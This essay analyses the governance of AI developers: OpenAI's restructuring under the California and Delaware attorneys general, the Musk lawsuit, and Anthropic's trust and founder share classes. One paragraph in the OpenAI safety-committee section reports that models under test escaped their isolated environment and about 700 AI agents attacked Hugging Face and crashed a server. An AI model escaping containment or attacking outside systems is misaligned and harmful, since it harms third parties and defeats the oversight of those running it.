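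Employees who wanted their company to slow down could threaten to resign, and the company would have good reason to listen because losing them would set it back. But if they did resign, the employers most eager to hire them would be competitors that weren't slowing down. The same work might then continue elsewhere, as OpenAI's directors had reason to fear when Microsoft offered jobs to the company's staff.

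## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: a charity's legal rights and the company's restructuring

In December 2024, a year after OpenAI's board tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman, the company published a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The nonprofit is a charity, and state officials can go to court to protect a charity's assets and purpose. Altman's supporters had beaten the board by threatening to leave, but that threat was of little use against these officials. By October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured terms that let the nonprofit keep the power to appoint the company's directors, but that also let OpenAI drop several older safeguards.

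### Why a charity cannot simply change course

A charity has no shareholders who could agree to change its purpose, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose its donors funded. Without this rule, founders could collect donations, build something valuable and then keep it for themselves.

OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's founding documents rule out "the private gain of any person", as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* stressed.

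This purpose is meant to help everyone on Earth, but everyone on Earth can't supervise a board. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents them by law, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy two officials, either of whom could sue. When the court held that the directors of Ben & Jerry's could not sue in the company's name, they had no such outsider to enforce their mission.

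Control of a business is a valuable asset, so a charity that gives it up should be paid for it. In late 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity, a stake that would have been worth about $3 billion at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. But The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen estimated the control alone was worth at least $30 billion.

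If the nonprofit needs control of the company to keep AGI safe, selling that control could defeat the charity's purpose, no matter how high the price.

### The plan and the retreat

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, a public benefit corporation would run the whole business, and the nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) concluded that the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder. Reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

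OpenAI argued that it should restructure because it needed ordinary shares to raise capital and to attract and keep skilled staff. This argument is about the mission as well as money, because a nonprofit that controls a failing AI developer can't do much to shape AGI. But it is a better reason for removing the limits on investors' returns than for ending the nonprofit's control.

In an April 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, former employees and legal scholars argued that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, and that the nonprofit's control existed to stop market pressure from overwhelming that purpose. They said that giving up this control would breach the directors' duty to the public. A separate group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney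 General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its principles.

By then OpenAI had changed the plan. On May 5 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. The Delaware Department of Justice said that Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, had prompted the change. OpenAI's leaders may also have wanted protection from a takeover. In February the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against an unsolicited bid by Elon Musk.

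Not For Private Gain objected again in a second letter, because directors of a public benefit corporation need only balance its mission against other interests, whereas the old company's operating agreement put the mission first. Appointing those directors would give the nonprofit less protection if the law allowed them to trade off the mission against profit. The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating, partly over this problem. California signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object.

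### Who owns and controls the new company

The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price, which will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

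The Foundation's power over the board comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. This stock carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell a material part of its assets or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that carry votes on directors.

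Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on shareholdings when the restructuring closed, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required the votes of Microsoft, which held 27%, and of investors holding about 40 of the 47 percentage points that belonged to neither Microsoft nor the Foundation. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacements. This makes it difficult for other shareholders to remove directors, though a director who expects them to try might still become more cautious about putting the mission first.

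On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On all other issues, they have the wide discretion that directors of a public benefit corporation usually have.

### The safety committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the enterprise. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives everything its directors receive.

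According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. This is evidence that the committee's power exists in practice, but without knowing how long the delays were or what they cost, we can't tell how the company would respond to an order that threatened its profits.

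In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the isolated environment in which the company was testing them, and about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not have to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. The models had not been released, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee's remit does cover the development of models, but the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

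The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September 2026, the Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. Like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, the committee will usually have to accept the company's recommendations. More staff would probably strengthen the committee more than additional legal powers.

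### What the attorneys general can enforce

The two states obtained 20 commitments between them, most of which appear in both documents. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of the Class N rights. California can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

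The attorneys general also keep their usual power over charities. They could sue if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They have no automatic veto over proposed changes, so an attorney general who disliked one would have three weeks to study it and then have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

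Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit governance, argued in Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. The separate duty on safety and security decisions, which is in the company's charter, partly addresses this problem. But OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. A company that wanted to avoid the duty could classify a decision as commercial.

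### What the law changed

Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement compared three arrangements: the structure OpenAI had from 2019, the plan of December 2024 and the outcome.

| Safeguard | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety decisions |
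| Attorneys general's oversight | Covered the business through the nonprofit | Almost none | Covers the Foundation's powers and the 20 commitments |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept as a principle, but not in the company's charter |
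| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Charitable giving | Little | Health care, education and science | $25 billion pledged for health and for protection against AI risks |

The nonprofit did much better than it would have under the December 2024 plan, but it lost the direct control of the business and the right to govern AGI that it had under the old structure. Microsoft's license had excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to sell AGI. Not For Private Gain called the loss of that option "poignant".

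OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps or the warrant, so it is hard to know whether the nonprofit gained financially. Suppose the caps would have limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would receive $130 billion under the new terms, compared with about $10 billion under the old ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1.3 trillion plus whatever the warrant added, compared with about $4 trillion under the old terms. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but probably much worse in the extreme case that the caps were designed for. Because the warrant pays only if the company grows enormously within a fixed time, it may also make the Foundation favor speed.

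The restructuring also changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. A future board would have more alternatives than the directors had in 2023, though Microsoft will still have influence because its contracts are so large.

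The attorneys general succeeded where the 2023 board had failed largely because they didn't need OpenAI's staff. If every researcher had resigned, the two officials would have kept their jobs and their authority over the charity. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Its best threat was probably to leave California. The agreement with Bonta mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first term keeps both headquarters in the state. The prospect of OpenAI leaving may therefore have made the terms more lenient.

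This is some of the best evidence for the legal-form view. Public officials made a company's leaders accept limits they had left out of their plan, and the business kept growing. But the leaders still got ordinary shares, an end to the caps and a structure they could take to the stock market. The law stopped them from removing the nonprofit's control entirely, but they could bargain over nearly everything else.

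### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's main power is to dismiss the company's directors, so its own directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that if they became loyal mainly to the company, this power would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would instead shield them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is some evidence against that.

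OpenAI responds that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and make the mission and commercial success advance together. Two separate boards could repeat some of the trouble of 2023, when the directors knew too little about the company they supervised. People who sit on both boards at least see the same information. The attorneys general accepted most of the overlap but required shared directors to take yearly training on their different duties.

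The overlap also matters less for safety than for other subjects. A director who sits on both boards owes a duty to the mission at the Foundation and must consider only the mission on safety questions at the company, so the two legal duties agree on safety. They can differ on lobbying, for example, where the company's directors may consider profit. Personal loyalty and financial ties could still affect a director's judgment on any subject. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors for both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Not For Private Gain noted that both companies are significant customers of OpenAI.

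The attorneys general had also given the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and is only an observer at the company. This appears to satisfy Delaware's condition. California's wording refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, might have required an existing director to give up a company seat, but Christiano's appointment serves the same purpose.

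Even two separate directors out of 11 could decide a close dispute. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of the company's non-employee directors to vote for dismissing the chief executive, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reported that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board had been enough before. If nobody else has joined or left, the company has eight non-employee directors, so a dismissal needs six votes and any three of them can block it.

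Suppose five of the eight want to dismiss Altman and three refuse. The five would lose the vote at the company. But they also sit on the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano could join them for seven of the 11 votes. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, those seven could replace the three who refused. Without Kolter and Christiano, the five would be one vote short of a majority.

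The two-thirds rule would not by itself have prevented Altman's firing in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted against him. But it gives him more protection on a larger board, and it shows that key people can use a company's legal documents to strengthen their own position.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to undo its move away from its original nonprofit structure. He accused OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business out of it, and said that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the amount at stake at $150 billion. Musk continued his legal fight after the settlement with the attorneys general. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that a hasty deal could not "sanitize" unlawful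 conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

OpenAI's lawyers replied that there had never been a binding agreement to remain purely nonprofit, and that developing advanced AI required far more money than donations could supply. They also accused Musk of trying to sabotage a competitor. Musk's case was weaker because, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he had proposed in early 2018 to take control of OpenAI himself, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla.

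On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The law gives people a limited time to sue after they know, or should know, about a harm. Musk's three claims could survive only if the harm came after cutoff dates in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors found that it came earlier. Their verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she adopted it and dismissed the case.

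The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explained. It also did not rule that the restructuring was fair to the charity. The outcome is a poor guide to the strength of charity law, because a donor who sues too late loses even with a strong case. It does show that who enforces the law, and when, matters a great deal. Jennings began her review before OpenAI had published its plan and could negotiate over a deal that had not yet closed, while Musk asked a court to reverse changes that had begun years earlier.

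Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on such an appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026. His company xAI appealed to the same court that summer in a separate case over OpenAI's alleged theft of trade secrets.

### The planned stock market listing

The dismissal left OpenAI free to prepare to sell shares to the public. In November 2026, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December 1, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

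A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock and doesn't depend on its share of the company. But new shares would dilute its 26% stake and weaken its ability to block a two-thirds vote to remove directors. Thousands of small shareholders might find such a vote hard to organize, as investors in Saatchi & Saatchi did until David Herro brought them together.

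The California agreement protects the Foundation's control only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock. If investors made that a condition of a successful listing, nine of the 11 board members making the decision would also be directors of the company that needed the money. Bonta's office would probably be entitled to 21 days' notice, and could then ask a court to stop the board.

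## Anthropic: an independent trust and a controlling share for the founders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 under rules that give its new shareholders almost no say. An independent trust elects most of the directors, and seven founders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI, jointly control a single share that decides nearly every other shareholder vote. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic is not controlled by a charity that state officials can supervise, so its mission depends much more on the trust and the founders.

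### The trust and its powers

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. It amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic said at the time that the number of these directors would grow as time passed and the company raised more money, and would reach a majority of the board within four years. The same amendment gave a board seat to the investors in Series C and later rounds.

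The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, receive no shares, and often attend board meetings to advise on policy and safety.

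Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in June 2026. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which reduced the trust to three members. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), and one seat was still empty later that month.

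Cuéllar's move shows a weakness in the trust's independence. Trustees can't profit from a rising share price, but they can apparently take a job at the company right after supervising it. There is no evidence that he favored management as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid conflict with the people who could offer it.

The trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can act only through the directors it elects. If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, they would have to persuade those directors to vote against him, or replace them with others who would.

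They would also need enough directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), lists who held the seven board seats in early October. The common shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors holding preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

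This vacancy mattered because the charter let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei would normally decide if the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three. A conflict of interest would have kept him from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but a 3–3 vote would not have dismissed him either. The trust left one seat empty for months and so gave up the majority that Anthropic had promised it.

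After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was too strong as a legal claim, because a majority of Anthropic's directors could dismiss Amodei in one meeting, just as OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic's staff might then revolt, as OpenAI's did.

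### How shareholders could change or remove the trust

The trust's designers left shareholders a way to undo it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who had worked on the design, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the company would learn from experience and need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. The paper called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

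This provision drew early criticism. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also noted that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors meant to protect the mission could not sue in the company's name. At Anthropic, stockholders hold at least part of the right to go to court over the trust's conduct.

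Anthropic's charter protected the trust better than critics feared. According to loops, the version in force in October 2026 had no provision letting other shareholders override the trust. They could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. An earlier version, examined in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also required 75% of the board to approve changes to the trust's provisions. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so any two directors could have blocked a change.

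The power to remove the trust without its consent therefore probably came from the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. The trust also seems to have signed a separate voting agreement, likewise not public then, that might restrict whom it can appoint. The trust would also receive advance notice of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This would give it time to act through its directors, but it had no veto of its own.

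### The five classes of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 after a sale at $83 a share, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
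| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, with one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares keep Anthropic's large partners from gaining votes, though the shares generally become Class A if the partners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares. The fund can make donations and help workers affected by AI, but management cannot use the fund's stake to win shareholder votes. Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

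The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each member has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides. Any four members can therefore control more than half of the general vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often described as another co-founder, is not a member.

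The founders needed the special Class F share because they owned so little of the company. Each founder's ordinary shares carry about 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express, or about 11% for all seven. Class F raises their combined total to about 61%. Even if the founders split 4–3, the four who direct Class F have 56.5% of the vote, more than the other three founders and all outside shareholders combined.

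These votes barely depend on ownership. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing Class F's 50.1% of the votes, and a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over the Class F share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders each hold roughly 240 million shares, so four of them could keep control with about 19 million shares in total, or around 0.1% of the company's roughly 17 billion shares.

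This matters because the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. In an ordinary company, they would lose most of their votes by doing so. Dario Amodei has also kept the right to vote about 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors advise on how to spend the money.

If the founders cannot agree by a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the remaining six are tied. If 60% of the Class A votes are for a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count for it, and it passes. A deadlock leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders, so the founders have a strong incentive to settle their differences in private.

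### What ends the founders' control

Founders can lose their membership of Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or give cause for removal, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Lichtenberg reported that Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. The Straits Times adds that the count includes founders' successors, so the arrangement could outlast the founders' careers.

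These rules give Anthropic's founders a reason to stay, because a founder who quits gives up a vote on who controls the company. If five left without successors, the share would lapse. Maurice Saatchi, by contrast, had little left to lose at his old company once the board had removed him as chairman. The rules also spread key-person risk, because the voting arrangements would survive the loss of any one founder.

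When Class F ends, the employees' Class E shares end too, and the Class A shareholders gain control of general votes. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, expects the trust to run Anthropic once Class F ends, but thinks this will happen well after the period in which Anthropic expects the most dramatic advances in AI. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust will have the most power only after the decisions it was created for have been made.

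### Three votes under the new rules

The Class F and Class A shareholders together elect three directors: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, and a third whom Anthropic had not yet named when Reuters described the draft prospectus. If four founders backed one candidate for the third seat, and the other three founders and all the outside shareholders backed another, the four would win by 56.5% to 43.5%. Outside investors can decide the election only if the founders are deadlocked. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

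The founders' share carries no vote on the directors whom the trust elects. If the trustees wanted to replace Hastings with someone who would delay a profitable model, and every founder and investor objected, the trust's one share would usually decide, because the founders' 50.1% applies only to matters that go to stockholders generally.

Accounts of the trust's seats differ slightly. The Straits Times reported that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The prospectus cover supports this count, since it describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board's authorized members, but it says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect them, which leaves room for exceptions. Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus closely, agreed that the Class T directors form a majority but called one of their seats "trickier" than the rest.

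There are four Class T seats, but it is unclear whether the trust can fill all of them without anyone else's agreement. If it can, it could eventually get Amodei dismissed. If it can freely choose only three directors, it would have no more than the founders can elect, and the director in the remaining seat would decide any dispute between the two groups.

The outcome of a vote to change the trust is harder to determine. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits the prospectus, which lets Class E holders vote on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), an earlier report of the plan, also described the employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. In addition to their own 50.1%, the founders therefore need the support of employees, whose Class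 E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each has pledged to charity.

If stockholders kept their older power to change the trust by supermajority after the listing, counting Class F shares would also shift that power from outside investors towards the founders. Suppose a change needs two thirds of the general vote. If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 22%, and outside investors could remove the trust against the founders' wishes by voting together. Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch". If Class F shares count too, the founders have about 61%. They would still need another five or six points to change the trust, but they could veto any change because everyone else together has only 39%.

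In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no vote on who ran the company, so they threatened to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees can legally overrule the body that elects most of the board, without anyone having to resign. The same kind of alliance between leaders and staff that won at OpenAI would then have formal authority at Anthropic.

The employees who hold most Class E votes seem more likely to help the founders overrule a troublesome trust than to protect it. They work for the founders, who can affect their careers. They have promised much of their stock to charity, so their motives might be purer than those of OpenAI's signers, who were about to sell shares at a high price. But they may still want the charity to receive as much as possible.

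### Anthropic's reasons

In its prospectus, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned that they and the trust might make decisions that hurt the share price, and gave examples of decisions that had already meant passing up money. It had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model especially capable at cybersecurity, and had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

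These examples show that the founders were sometimes willing to give up revenue, but not that they needed Class F to do so, because they made those choices before the share existed. Anthropic's argument is about the future. While a company is private, its founders can largely choose its investors, but anyone can buy a listed company's shares. David Herro pushed out Maurice Saatchi with the support of funds that held a large minority of the votes. Without Class F, Anthropic's founders would have had about 22% of the general vote, and an investor campaign on that scale could have beaten them.

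UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reported that Anthropic also told investors its structure would make hostile mergers and attempts to remove directors more difficult. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still be outvoted and would face a board mostly chosen by the trust. This answers Hart and Zingales's worry that small shareholders will sell to a bidder who will pollute, because Anthropic's small shareholders have no control to sell.

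### What the critics object to

The simplest complaint is that public shareholders can supply capital but cannot change who runs the company. Protos wrote that they must take it on faith that the founders are fit stewards. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which allows it exemptions from some governance rules. Financial Express noted that Anthropic expects to use one of these exemptions, so its nominating committee will include directors who are not independent.

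Investors knew the terms before they bought and could have refused or paid less, so it is hard to argue that the founders took something from them. But the investors' agreement does less for the rest of humanity, whom the company's public purpose is supposed to benefit. Those people bought no shares, so they can neither vote on directors nor sue them for neglecting that purpose.

The trustees choose one another, so they are what Fried and Reiter call self-appointed mission guardians. A bad trustee could in principle help elect more bad trustees. Founders and employees might overrule the trust, which gives some protection against this but also makes the trust less useful against them.

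Another criticism concerns the trustees' backgrounds. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is intended to have. In late October its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz judged that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

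This weakness is real but easy to exaggerate, because the trustees choose directors and do not test models. A former central banker may be better than a machine learning researcher at judging whether a director will stand up to a powerful chief executive. But someone must also notice when there is a reason to do so, and trustees who can't assess a safety claim will usually have to rely on Anthropic's staff. The trustees could reduce this problem by filling a vacant board seat with someone who can assess such claims.

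The most serious objection may be that the structure protects Anthropic mainly from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* made the same point about AI developers generally. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, but they supply much of its computing power. According to Wall Street Journal figures that Mowshowitz quoted, Anthropic had committed to spend about $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it used what it bought.

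Having three suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them than OpenAI was on Microsoft in 2023. However, these contracts put steady pressure on it to earn revenue. If the trust's directors decided to hold back a major model for a year, no shareholder could stop them, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, which would have covered a delay for some time. Its revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, so it depends on continued growth to meet these commitments over their seven to ten years.

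Rivals create similar pressure. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents AI that helps to build better AI as central to the company's plans and warns that Anthropic will lose to competitors if it doesn't achieve this. Class F can protect the founders from an impatient fund manager, but they may still believe that the company must keep up.

### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Many technology founders use share classes to keep control. Lichtenberg cited data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries, 41% of newly listed companies did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

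Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, as Weinberg and Pau reported. SpaceX gave Elon Musk supervoting shares before it listed in June 2026. In both companies, legal form makes a key person very hard to remove. Meta's board depends on Zuckerberg's votes, so it cannot easily discipline him even if investors lose faith in him.

The Straits Times gave an example of the downside of founder control. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, those shareholders could not pass a resolution without him. Nobody can know whether Meta would have acted sooner if all shares had carried equal votes, since many of its other investors may also have cared mainly about profit.

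Share prices give little sign that investors dislike such arrangements. In Ritter's data, technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that unequal votes improve performance, because the most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can demand extra votes.

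Anthropic's arrangement follows the one at the software company Palantir more closely, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Both companies give several founders a fixed share of the vote as long as they keep a minimum shareholding. Anthropic limits any one person's control more than Meta and SpaceX do, because Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree before he can direct Class F, and even all seven founders together cannot use it to elect most of the board.

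The first limit matters more if the founders are independent of one another. Two of the seven are siblings, and the group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI. The founders have rarely had to form a majority against their chief executive, Dario Amodei, so they may act much like a single shareholder. The limit would matter most after a falling-out, when four of the other founders could outvote him without any outside investor's support.

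The origin of Class F also supports part of the key-people view. Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to approve the new structure. They had more votes than the founders and could have refused. They presumably agreed because they thought the company was worth more under these seven people than without them. This is the kind of bargain that Hamdani and Kastiel described.

### Two decisions in 2026

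In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause AI development regardless of what its competitors did. The Next Web reported that the critics behind a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the prospectus. Anthropic will embed outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but considers most other measures for slowing development worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them.

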